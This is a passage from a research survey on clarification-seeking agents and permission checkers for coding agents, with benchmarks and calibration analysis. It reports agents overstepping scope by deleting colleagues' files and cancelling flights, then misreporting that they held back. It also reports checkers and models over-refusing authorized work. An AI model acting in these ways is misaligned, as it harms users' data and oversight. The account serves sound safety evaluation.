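A model can therefore be confident and correct, as these experiments measure it, when its confidence doesn't indicate whether it should go ahead. It may give the exact energy needed to ignite a firework display, and P(True) will be high whether a show organizer or a bomb-maker is asking. If a coding agent generates ten plans for the branch cleanup and all of them delete the shared copies, semantic entropy is zero, although the user may have meant the local ones.

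Developers could instead ask the model, for example, whether the user wanted this action, and get a probability in the same way. They would have to recalibrate that probability on labelled cases, as Moon did with P(True). For branch deletions, they could get a few hundred labels by asking programmers what they had meant. For the firework question, they would have only other readers' guesses as labels.

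## Experiments on agents that ask when a request is unclear

A coding agent may be unsure of its next step because the task is hard or because the user left something out. Suppose it gives its plan a 60% chance of being right in two cases. In one, the user has described a bug exactly, but the agent can't tell which of two functions causes it. In the other, the user has asked it to "clean up old branches", and the agent plans to delete the local copies but isn't sure the user meant those. Asking the user would settle the second case but not the first, because the user doesn't know where the bug is either. If the agent asks whenever its overall confidence is below 0.9, it will ask in both cases.

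### Whether a question can reduce the uncertainty

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into epistemic, which more data or a better model would reduce, and aleatoric, which nothing would reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this division breaks down once a system can ask questions. For example, the answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. If a chatbot has only those words to go on, no amount of training data can reduce its uncertainty about the country. It can reduce that uncertainty by asking where the user lives, but the uncertainty becomes irreducible again when the chatbot stops asking. Following earlier work in engineering, Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two labels only record which uncertainties a designer intends to reduce.

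They write the chatbot's prediction as an average over the tasks t that the user might have in mind. With a finite number of tasks, it is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)$$

The total is 60% for both the branch request and the bug. For the branch request, P(t | x) is spread over two readings, and the agent knows what to do under each. The bug has only one reading, but P(y | t) is spread out.

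A clarifying question also helps only if the user can answer it and does so truthfully. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that users may not know the missing detail. A bomb-maker who asks about fireworks knows the purpose of the request but will lie about it. The experiments below all assume that the user has no reason to mislead the agent.

### Robots that ask when several actions remain plausible

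*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The options are labelled A to E, and each one's score is the probability the model gives its letter. If only one option scores above a cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several do, it shows them to the person and asks which is right.

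The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that Bista and colleagues later used to filter email. For each of N instructions with known right answers, the researchers record how far the right option's score falls short of 1. They sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest, take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the target failure rate, and subtract it from 1 to get the cut-off. With 99 instructions and ε = 0.15, they take the 85th shortfall. If that shortfall is 0.70, the cut-off is 0.30. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal one 0.35 then asks, because both scores are above the cut-off. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl is above it, so the robot goes ahead with that one.

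This guarantees that the right option is above the cut-off in at least 1 − ε of new cases, even if the scores are badly calibrated. If the person always picks the right option when asked, the robot chooses correctly at least that often. Poor scores lead to more questions rather than more errors. In the kitchen task, KnowNo asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last two answer letters. It met the 85% target with both models. For plans with several steps, the researchers use the lowest score that any right step receives, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

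KnowNo asked less often than a simpler method that adds options until their total probability reaches a set level. In the kitchen, that method had to ask in 81% of cases to get the same share of plans right. But when a robot arm sorted food on a table with a target of only 75%, KnowNo still needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

The guarantee requires new instructions to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It also requires people to answer faithfully, which they may stop doing if the robot asks too often. And it counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave or chooses the wrong drawer.

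Certifying a higher success rate requires a larger sample. The researchers used 400 instructions and required 99% confidence, so they could certify a success rate of at most about 98.9%. Certifying 99.9% would take about 4,600 instructions.

Later work tried to reduce the number of questions or make the guarantee hold more evenly. *LBAP* (2024) added a check on whether the robot could carry out each option. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tuned the language model with a penalty for leaving a rival action above the cut-off alongside the right one, which lowered the share of steps that needed help. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested help requests when objects were new or in unfamiliar positions, where the conformal guarantee no longer formally holds. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) set a separate cut-off for each type of query,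 because a single cut-off protected some types better than others. *Conf-Gen* (2026) applied the idea to chatbots, guaranteeing that in a chosen share of conversations the user's question is unambiguous before the chatbot answers. A higher share requires the chatbot to ask more questions.

None of these experiments separates an unclear instruction from a hard task. Several options can pass KnowNo's cut-off either because the person was vague or because the model can't work out which action would succeed.

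### Separate scores for the action and the request

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the agent two scores. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning, then its request uncertainty u, then its next action and finally its action confidence c, with an explanation of each score. The prompt defines three points on the scale for u:

- 0: the request has exactly one correct reading.
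- 0.5: the user probably has a preference that they didn't state.
- 1: critical details are missing.

If u is at or above a threshold θ, normally 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. Both scores stay in its history, so it can use them at later steps. The method needs only a prompt, so it also works with commercial models that return only text.

Matsnev tested it on WebShop, a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Half of the tasks had a detail removed, such as the color of a shirt or the place to put a mug. If an agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full instruction and continued. The two baselines each elicited a single confidence score, which ReAct+UE discarded after each step and UAM kept in the history. The table shows the average F1 for five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B).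 F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of unclear tasks that led to a question. The last column shows the F1 of an agent that asks about every task.

| Benchmark | ReAct+UE | UAM | Separate scores | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| WebShop | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

On ALFWorld, separating the scores raised F1 by 73% over ReAct+UE and by 36% over UAM. The relative gains on WebShop were even larger. But the resulting F1 is hardly better than that of always asking on ALFWorld, and much worse on WebShop. On WebShop, the agents correctly decided whether to ask in only 49% of tasks on average. GPT-OSS-120B asked about a quarter of the unclear tasks and more than four-fifths of the clear ones, perhaps because it also asked when no product matched a detailed description.

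No single threshold suited every model. On ALFWorld, average F1 was 0.71 at θ = 0.25, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.50 at 0.75. DeepSeek did best at 0.75, with an F1 of 0.88, but GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions at that threshold and its F1 fell to 0.07.

GLM-4.7 asked questions on about 64% of the unclear WebShop tasks at θ = 0.25 and about 83% at θ = 0.5, although raising a threshold on fixed scores cannot make an agent ask more often. Each threshold had its own run and was written into the prompt, so it may have changed the scores, as Moon suspected with trivia questions. The difference could also be chance, since each run had at most 100 tasks.

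Half of the benchmark's tasks are unclear by design, and this share affects which threshold looks best. On ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on about 64% of unclear tasks and 24% of clear ones at θ = 0.25. At 0.75, it asked on about 30% of unclear tasks and almost no clear ones. The table shows GLM-4.7's F1 on the benchmark and what it would be if only a tenth of the tasks were unclear.

| Share of unclear tasks | F1 at θ = 0.25 | F1 at θ = 0.75 |
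|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.45 |

F1 also ignores how bad a wrong guess would be, which the act-or-ask formula from the theory of the reject option takes into account.

The action confidence was badly calibrated, and GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every benchmark (ECE 0.24 to 0.66). Matsnev concludes that such scores can rank attempts but can't serve as probabilities without recalibration. On the standard ALFWorld tasks, the geometric mean of an agent's confidence over all its steps predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, but random numbers in place of the confidences did about as well, at 0.92 to 0.94. Failed attempts took more steps, and the geometric mean tends to fall as the number of steps grows, so a good ranking may not show that the confidences are informative.

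The extra scoring may also distract the agent from its task. Average success fell from 28.6% with ReAct+UE to 27.0% with separate scores, though a drop of that size could easily be chance. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents using their reasoning to judge whether the request was clear.

### Signals inside the model

A designer with access to a model's activations can try to read the missing information from them instead. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (not the paper by Abdaljalil and colleagues with the same main title), Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three kinds of unanswerable question: math problems with a quantity missing, questions paired with a passage that lacked the answer, and questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

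Probes transferred well between datasets with the same kind of question. Across six open models, probes trained on one set of math problems had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 on another, and the range for passages was 0.77 to 0.90. But probes trained on one set of questions that nobody can answer were close to chance on one of the math sets. The researchers leave open whether the models represent these kinds separately, because in some models the gap shrank after they removed the part of the signal that was predictable from the question's wording.

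They then used a probe as a gate that made the model abstain when the estimated probability of an unanswerable question exceeded a threshold. The gate had to judge each kind of question with a probe trained on the other kinds. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Threshold | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Wrongly abstained on answerable questions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.8% | 72.6% | 57.5% |
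| 0.5 | 86.1% | 64.3% | 58.9% |
| 0.9 | 78.1% | 47.5% | 60.3% |

Even at 0.9, the gate withheld nearly half of the answers it should have let through. A one-line instruction to abstain did better, at 63.6%. The gate's probabilities had been calibrated on other kinds of question. For the two models examined in detail, the gate fired on 94% to 99% of the math problems and on none of the questions about passages from one dataset. Within single datasets, the scores ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight cases, so the ranking mostly transferred to new material even though the threshold did not.

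Conversations were harder still. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one piece at a time. Probes trained on single questions typically predicted that the model had enough information one or two turns before it did. Probes trained on conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but a simple classifier that used only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91.

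With such a probe deciding when to ask a simulated user for more information, 74% to 88% of interventions came while information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% with random timing. Using the probe improved the final answers of two of the four models but made Qwen's worse. Qwen did no better with a gate that used the true labels (72% correct) than with no gate (76%). It did best, at 84%, when everything the user had said was restated just before it gave its final answer.

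One reason is that a chatbot can easily correct an early answer. In one conversation, Qwen calculated that a baker would earn $144 from her muffins, then revised the figure to $108 after being told that she was giving a quarter of them away. A coding agent that deletes a branch too early may be unable to restore it, so good timing probably matters more for such an agent than these results suggest.

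### Choosing what to ask

An agent that decides to ask also has to choose a question. Suppose a user writes "delete the old login branch and let the team know". Two branches have "login" in their names, and the team uses both email and chat. That makes four readings, and if they are equally likely, the agent's uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Asking "Which branch?" leaves two readings, or 1 bit, so the question gains 1 bit. Asking "Do you mean the first branch, and an email?" settles everything if the answer is yes, but three times out of four the answer is no and three readings remain. Its average gain is 2 − ¾ log₂ 3, or 0.81 bits. In general, the expected information gain of a question Q about a goal G is

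$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = H(G \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[H(G \mid x, Q, A)\bigr]$$

where H is entropy, A is the user's answer and x is the conversation so far.

Real requests have too many possible goals and answers to calculate how much a question would reveal about the user's goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small model on tasks whose true goal was known. The training rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the model's average log-probability for the words of that goal. Not asking earned zero, so a distracting question that lowered the log-probability scored worse than no question. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, so that vague questions would not be rewarded too.

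The researchers tested the trained model as a helper to five agents on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.0%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. The paper reports a gain of 3.7 points, but its figures for the individual agents give 3.4. An untrained model with almost five times as many parameters asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. When they forced one agent to take more questions, its success rate peaked at an intermediate number and then leveled off or fell.

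The gain is modest, and most of it comes from the airline tasks, of which there were only 50. The method also needs known goals for training.

Information gain also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. In the login example, "Email or chat?" and "Which branch?" each gain 1 bit. Suppose deleting the wrong branch is a loss of 100, using the wrong channel is a loss of 1 and asking a question is a loss of 1. The total expected loss is 50.5 if the agent acts without asking, 1.5 if it asks about the branch first and 51 if it asks about the channel first.

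*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses questions by how much they would improve the outcome. The agent keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. For each candidate question, it simulates the answers these guesses imply and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning test, its plans satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked.

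When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the agent often rated asking as no better than acting at once, as the theory predicts for mistakes that are easy to undo. However, language models supplied both the simulated answers and the estimates of value, and the users were simulated too. An agent that wrongly rates a deletion as easy to correct would delete without asking, even though asking matters most in such cases.

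### Whether agents stop when they should

Agents that haven't been trained or prompted to ask for clarification vary widely in how often they do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. An agent that asks about everything would score well on this measure. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds facts the agent needs, and scores the precision of the agent's questions as well as whether it completes the task.

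*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task that the agent should carry out and a version with a single change that should make it stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. Refusing and asking both count as stopping. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops gets zero, and one that decides at random gets at most 25%.

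The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and stopped on 59.1% of those they shouldn't. A model's ability to do a task was almost unrelated to its ability to recognize when it should leave that task alone. Newer models now exist, but progress in completing tasks doesn't guarantee progress in stopping correctly. Later GPT-5 versions acted correctly more often than earlier ones but stopped correctly less often.

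Accuracy varied widely by type of problem. Models handled 67% of pairs correctly when the agent lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% when sources conflicted. For requests with an ambiguous action, the category closest to "clean up old branches", the best model reached 53%.

Models were also no more careful when an action would change something, although in theory the threshold should be much higher for such actions. In the versions where they should have stopped, they declined or asked in 63% of tasks that involved a change and in 62% of tasks that only required a report. In 2.6% of these runs, the agent acted and then described itself as having held back. Seven models, for example, canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A threshold on the final message would come too late to prevent such actions.

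*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found the same indifference to damage in agents that manage software systems. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the request didn't identify it, and vague wording did little harm when only one target was possible. On shared systems, such as those that deploy software, the rate of actions that reached too far was between 60% and 77%. Whether an agent asked also depended on the software it ran in. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's Codex program but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after a trial run without telling the user why. The paper recommends that a person approve actions on shared systems, however certain the agent is.

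## Tests of permission checkers and of the people they replace

Asking a person to approve an agent's risky actions helps only if the person reads the requests. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one proposal in 1,000 were unauthorized. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Several companies now let a permission checker decide instead.

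### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched its permission checker, auto mode, in March 2026. The company's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, introduced it as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. It became the default on several plans in August, and Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists it as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and do other routine work without a check. Before most other actions, such as shell commands, the checker reviews the user's messages, the commands the agent has issued and the project's standing instructions. It isn't given the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the output of most commands, which may include instructions planted in a file or web page. When Anthropic added explanations and outputs, the checker did worse on a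 test set of unauthorized actions. Of the combinations Anthropic tried, giving the checker only the commands produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The checker's main rule is that anything the agent chose itself is unauthorized until the user approves it. A user who says "clean up my branches" has not authorized a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. An approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" (overwrite the history on the server) is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. A valid approval normally covers only one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but it can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

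The checker works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. If the action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a rule that counts blocks and uses no probabilities. If false blocks hit 0.4% of legitimate actions at random, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. In practice they cluster, and according to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the checker lacks context about the user's systems. The user then likely knows something the checker doesn't, and in that case the deferral rule favors returning control to the user.

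Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The agent still asks when the user's prompt relies on it to do so, but the checker will more often have to handle doubts that a question could have settled.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured both stages on its employees' real use of Claude Code and on synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside the company.

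| | False-block rate (10,000 real actions) | Miss rate (52 real unauthorized actions) | Miss rate (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage sees only flagged actions and can only clear them, so false blocks can only fall and misses can only rise. It cleared about 95% of the actions that the fast stage had wrongly flagged and about 11% of the real unauthorized actions that it had rightly flagged. That is a favorable exchange, but whether it is worth making depends on the costs. With π as the base rate of unauthorized actions, H as the loss from a miss and B as the loss from a false block, adding the reasoning stage lowers the expected loss if

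$$\frac{H}{B} < \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{0.085-0.004}{0.17-0.066} \approx 0.78\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If one action in 1,000 is unauthorized, the reasoning stage is worth using only when a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. After a false block, the agent usually has to retry once. Losing an afternoon's work may be less than 780 times as bad as a retry, but losing a production database is surely more than that. A designer who followed Chow's rule would therefore skip the reasoning stage for the most destructive commands. Anthropic has since taken a step in this direction with a category of actions that the checker should never approve, including sending secrets outside.

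The figure of 780 is very rough because the 17% is only nine cases out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. Even if the other three rates in the formula were exact, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 350 to 5,800. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over several runs.

The 52 cases also come only from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes unauthorized actions that nobody noticed, and a checker may well miss those more often than the ones people caught.

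In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions to fix this, but every change made the checker worse overall.

OpenAI has a similar checker for its coding agent, Codex, and reports similar results. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that, out of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, the checker reviewed 720 and approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found another route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The checker missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its task.

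### Tests with ambiguous requests

Independent researchers found far higher miss rates when they made the requests ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. The tasks involved deleting branches, canceling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing old files. In one version, the user names the job to cancel, while in a vaguer one the user says that the stale jobs for a range of tickets "could use attention". Some jobs in that range belong to colleagues.

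The agent tried to change something 253 times.

| Actions | Unauthorized actions let through | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the checker reviewed | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

Auto mode treats actions like the other 93 (37% of the total) as routine and does not send them to the checker, so a better checker would not have stopped any of the 93.

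Among the actions it reviewed, the checker blocked 30% of the unauthorized ones (a miss rate of 70%) and 32% of the authorized ones, so its verdicts did not help distinguish authorized actions from unauthorized ones. The earlier factor for an imperfect reviewer, 1 − m − f (with miss rate m and false-block rate f), is about −0.02 here, compared with 0.83 for Anthropic's own figures.

When a task moved from a low-impact system to a high-impact one such as production, the checker blocked 25% of unauthorized actions, up from 12%, but it also blocked 35% of authorized actions, up from 9%. Chow's rule recommends blocking more readily when more is at stake, but this can't help much if the scores don't separate authorized from unauthorized actions.

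The 17% and 81% figures can both be right because they describe different cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had already struck someone as wrong, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as two jobs for the same ticket with different owners. They also counted actions that never reached the checker. A product's miss rate in use depends on the mix of cases its users produce, which neither study measured. If a quarter of unauthorized actions were as ambiguous as the benchmark's, and a checker missed 70% of those and 17% of the rest, its overall miss rate would be about 30%.

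### Rules that nobody had stated

The benchmark's labels also need checking, though Ji and colleagues describe them as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products and checked where those limits came from. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the agents proposed, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of any earlier command.

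In one case, a user asked an agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The request didn't mention owners, but the reference answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

During the tasks, Claude Code's checker missed 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorized ones. The figures were 80% and 31% for the checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code, and 93% and 10% for the one in Codex. As in the earlier study, none of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

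Most people would expect an assistant to leave colleagues' files alone without being told, so these are real errors. Auto mode's rule that the agent's choices are unauthorized should have caught many of these errors. But the agent also had to infer which of the user's own files to delete, so applying the rule strictly would block correct deletions too.

Yang and colleagues then replayed the recorded actions, changing one condition at a time. They first substituted a stronger model from the same company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached its reasoning stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

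Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models judged both risk and the user's intention better. The two findings are compatible if OpenAI's cases contained the information needed to decide them, because no model can apply a rule that is missing from the case.

In the next test, the researchers added one sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and component, for example that the agent may delete only Alex's development files for the login system. The checkers then judged the same actions again.

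| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from those above because this was a fresh run. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, so its miss rate is uncertain by more than ten percentage points. The drop to 8% is much larger than this uncertainty.

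Both kinds of error fell for every product, although the change in false blocks for Codex could be chance. Moving a threshold can't reduce both, but the stated rule did because it gave the checkers evidence that distinguished actions they should allow from actions they should block.

Yang and colleagues ran the same procedure on nine models. In the pooled miss rates, facts about the target helped only after the rule was known.

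| What the checker sees | Original request | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| Also the output of earlier commands | 62% | 2% |
| Also the target's current owner and status | 59% | 1% |

If the user never said whether colleagues' files are off limits, knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't show whether using it is allowed. Once the user has stated a rule, permission depends on the owner. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and the owner may appear only in the output of an earlier command. With the rule stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without those outputs and 4% with them.

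This shows the drawback of hiding outputs from the checker. Claude Code and Qwen Code hide them, whereas Codex's reviewer also sees relevant outputs and can run read-only checks, according to OpenAI. It may be safer for the product to collect such facts itself and give them to the checker. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and shows the checker the result. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker with synthetic attacks, Anthropic also gave it more context of this kind. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

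Some errors remained even when the checker had the rule. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorized an action and, separately, how risky it is. In one run with stated rules, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

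A low potential loss raises the threshold for blocking under Chow's rule. But when the user has forbidden an action outright, the probability p that it is unauthorized is close to 1, so the expected loss from blocking it, (1 − p)B, is close to zero. Blocking is then right even if the action would do little damage.

### Why calibration can't supply a missing rule

Suppose 100 users ask an agent to delete stale files. Sixty mean only their own files and 40 mean everyone's. In each case the agent proposes deleting a colleague's file, and a perfectly calibrated checker gives a probability of 0.6 that this is unauthorized. With a threshold below 0.6, the checker blocks all 100 deletions, 40 of them wrongly. With a threshold above 0.6, it allows all 100, 60 of them wrongly.

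Better calibration can't improve on this, because the 0.6 is already correct. It can only help the system judge that a question is worth the interruption. Asking "Only your own files?" or consulting a standing rule would settle every case.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that score an agent's action against a list of rules, such as "permanently deletes data". When each rule was defined in one sentence, the strongest models detected 85% to 90% of hazards. Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover raised detection for all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and reduced false alarms for 21. One model, Jev 1.14, interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions with the examples, down from 77 without them.

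Three strong models kept their gains in detection when Beno rewrote the examples as ordinary prose, so the gains came from the clearer boundary. Beno used a threshold of 0.5 throughout and did no recalibration. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of checking, and the actions were synthetic, but others can repeat the test with the released data.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact about authorization. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send out a client's contact list, and the agent should comply if the memo's author is a verified colleague but refuse if the author is an unverified outsider. When the system withheld this fact, the two versions looked identical, and ten models handled both correctly only by luck, in 5.8% of pairs. When the system labeled the source and listed what the user was allowed to do,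 the figure rose to 49%.

Even then, the models failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests. The reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive. Ji and colleagues saw a similar pattern in auto mode. The models respond to how dangerous a request looks even when told that it is allowed. Stating the rule is therefore necessary in such cases, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

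The agent also receives the stated rule, and this may matter more than the rule's effect on the checker. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks on all three products with the rules included, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. With the original requests, 13 to 54 of the 128 tasks had ended with an out-of-scope change, depending on the product. The share of tasks with the correct final result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

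These results are a best case because the researchers took the rules from the answer key. Real users would have to write the rules themselves, and would forget some. Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete rules, or how often an agent would have to ask to fill the gaps. Their evidence on misses also comes from one benchmark, whose designers deliberately left the scope vague.

### How well people do the same job

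A checker that misses 17% of unauthorized actions is worse than a careful reviewer but much better than an inattentive one. To find out which kind of reviewer is the fairer comparison, Anthropic commissioned the trial mentioned earlier, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

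The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

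Letting testers overrule the checker would have been far worse, because they approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. A system that passed every blocked command to them would have stopped only 13%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for the current auto mode, because a user who sees a prompt only after repeated blocks has more reason to read it than a tester clicking through dozens.

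The testers did poorly even early in a session, when they stopped about 17% of dangerous commands. That rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the beginning.

Even so, the testers did worse at every stage than Turan's simulated reviewer, whose reliability never fell below 20%. If real approvers resemble these testers, sending them fewer requests would recover about 12 percentage points, which would be useful but wouldn't make them reliable.

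### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that did better in it. The setting was also artificial, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the agent deleted something. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A programmer may read more carefully when their own database is at risk.

Participants in the permission-policy study mentioned earlier stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. The share that people catch evidently varies widely with the setting, and 13.6% is only one value.

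The trial also did not compare false-block rates, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% comes from separate data, recorded among Anthropic employees several months earlier, and Anthropic gives no such rate for the testers.

People approve 97% of prompts, so if nearly all prompts in ordinary use are legitimate, they wrongly block roughly 3% of them at most. With a miss rate of 86.4%, 1 − m − f is about 0.11. When a miss is much worse than a false block, asking such a person is therefore worthwhile only if the interruption does less than about a ninth as much harm as wrongly blocking an action. For someone who has already answered 50 prompts, 1 − m − f falls to about 0.02.

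Records from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

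The comparison also leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order.

### Approval fatigue outside the trial

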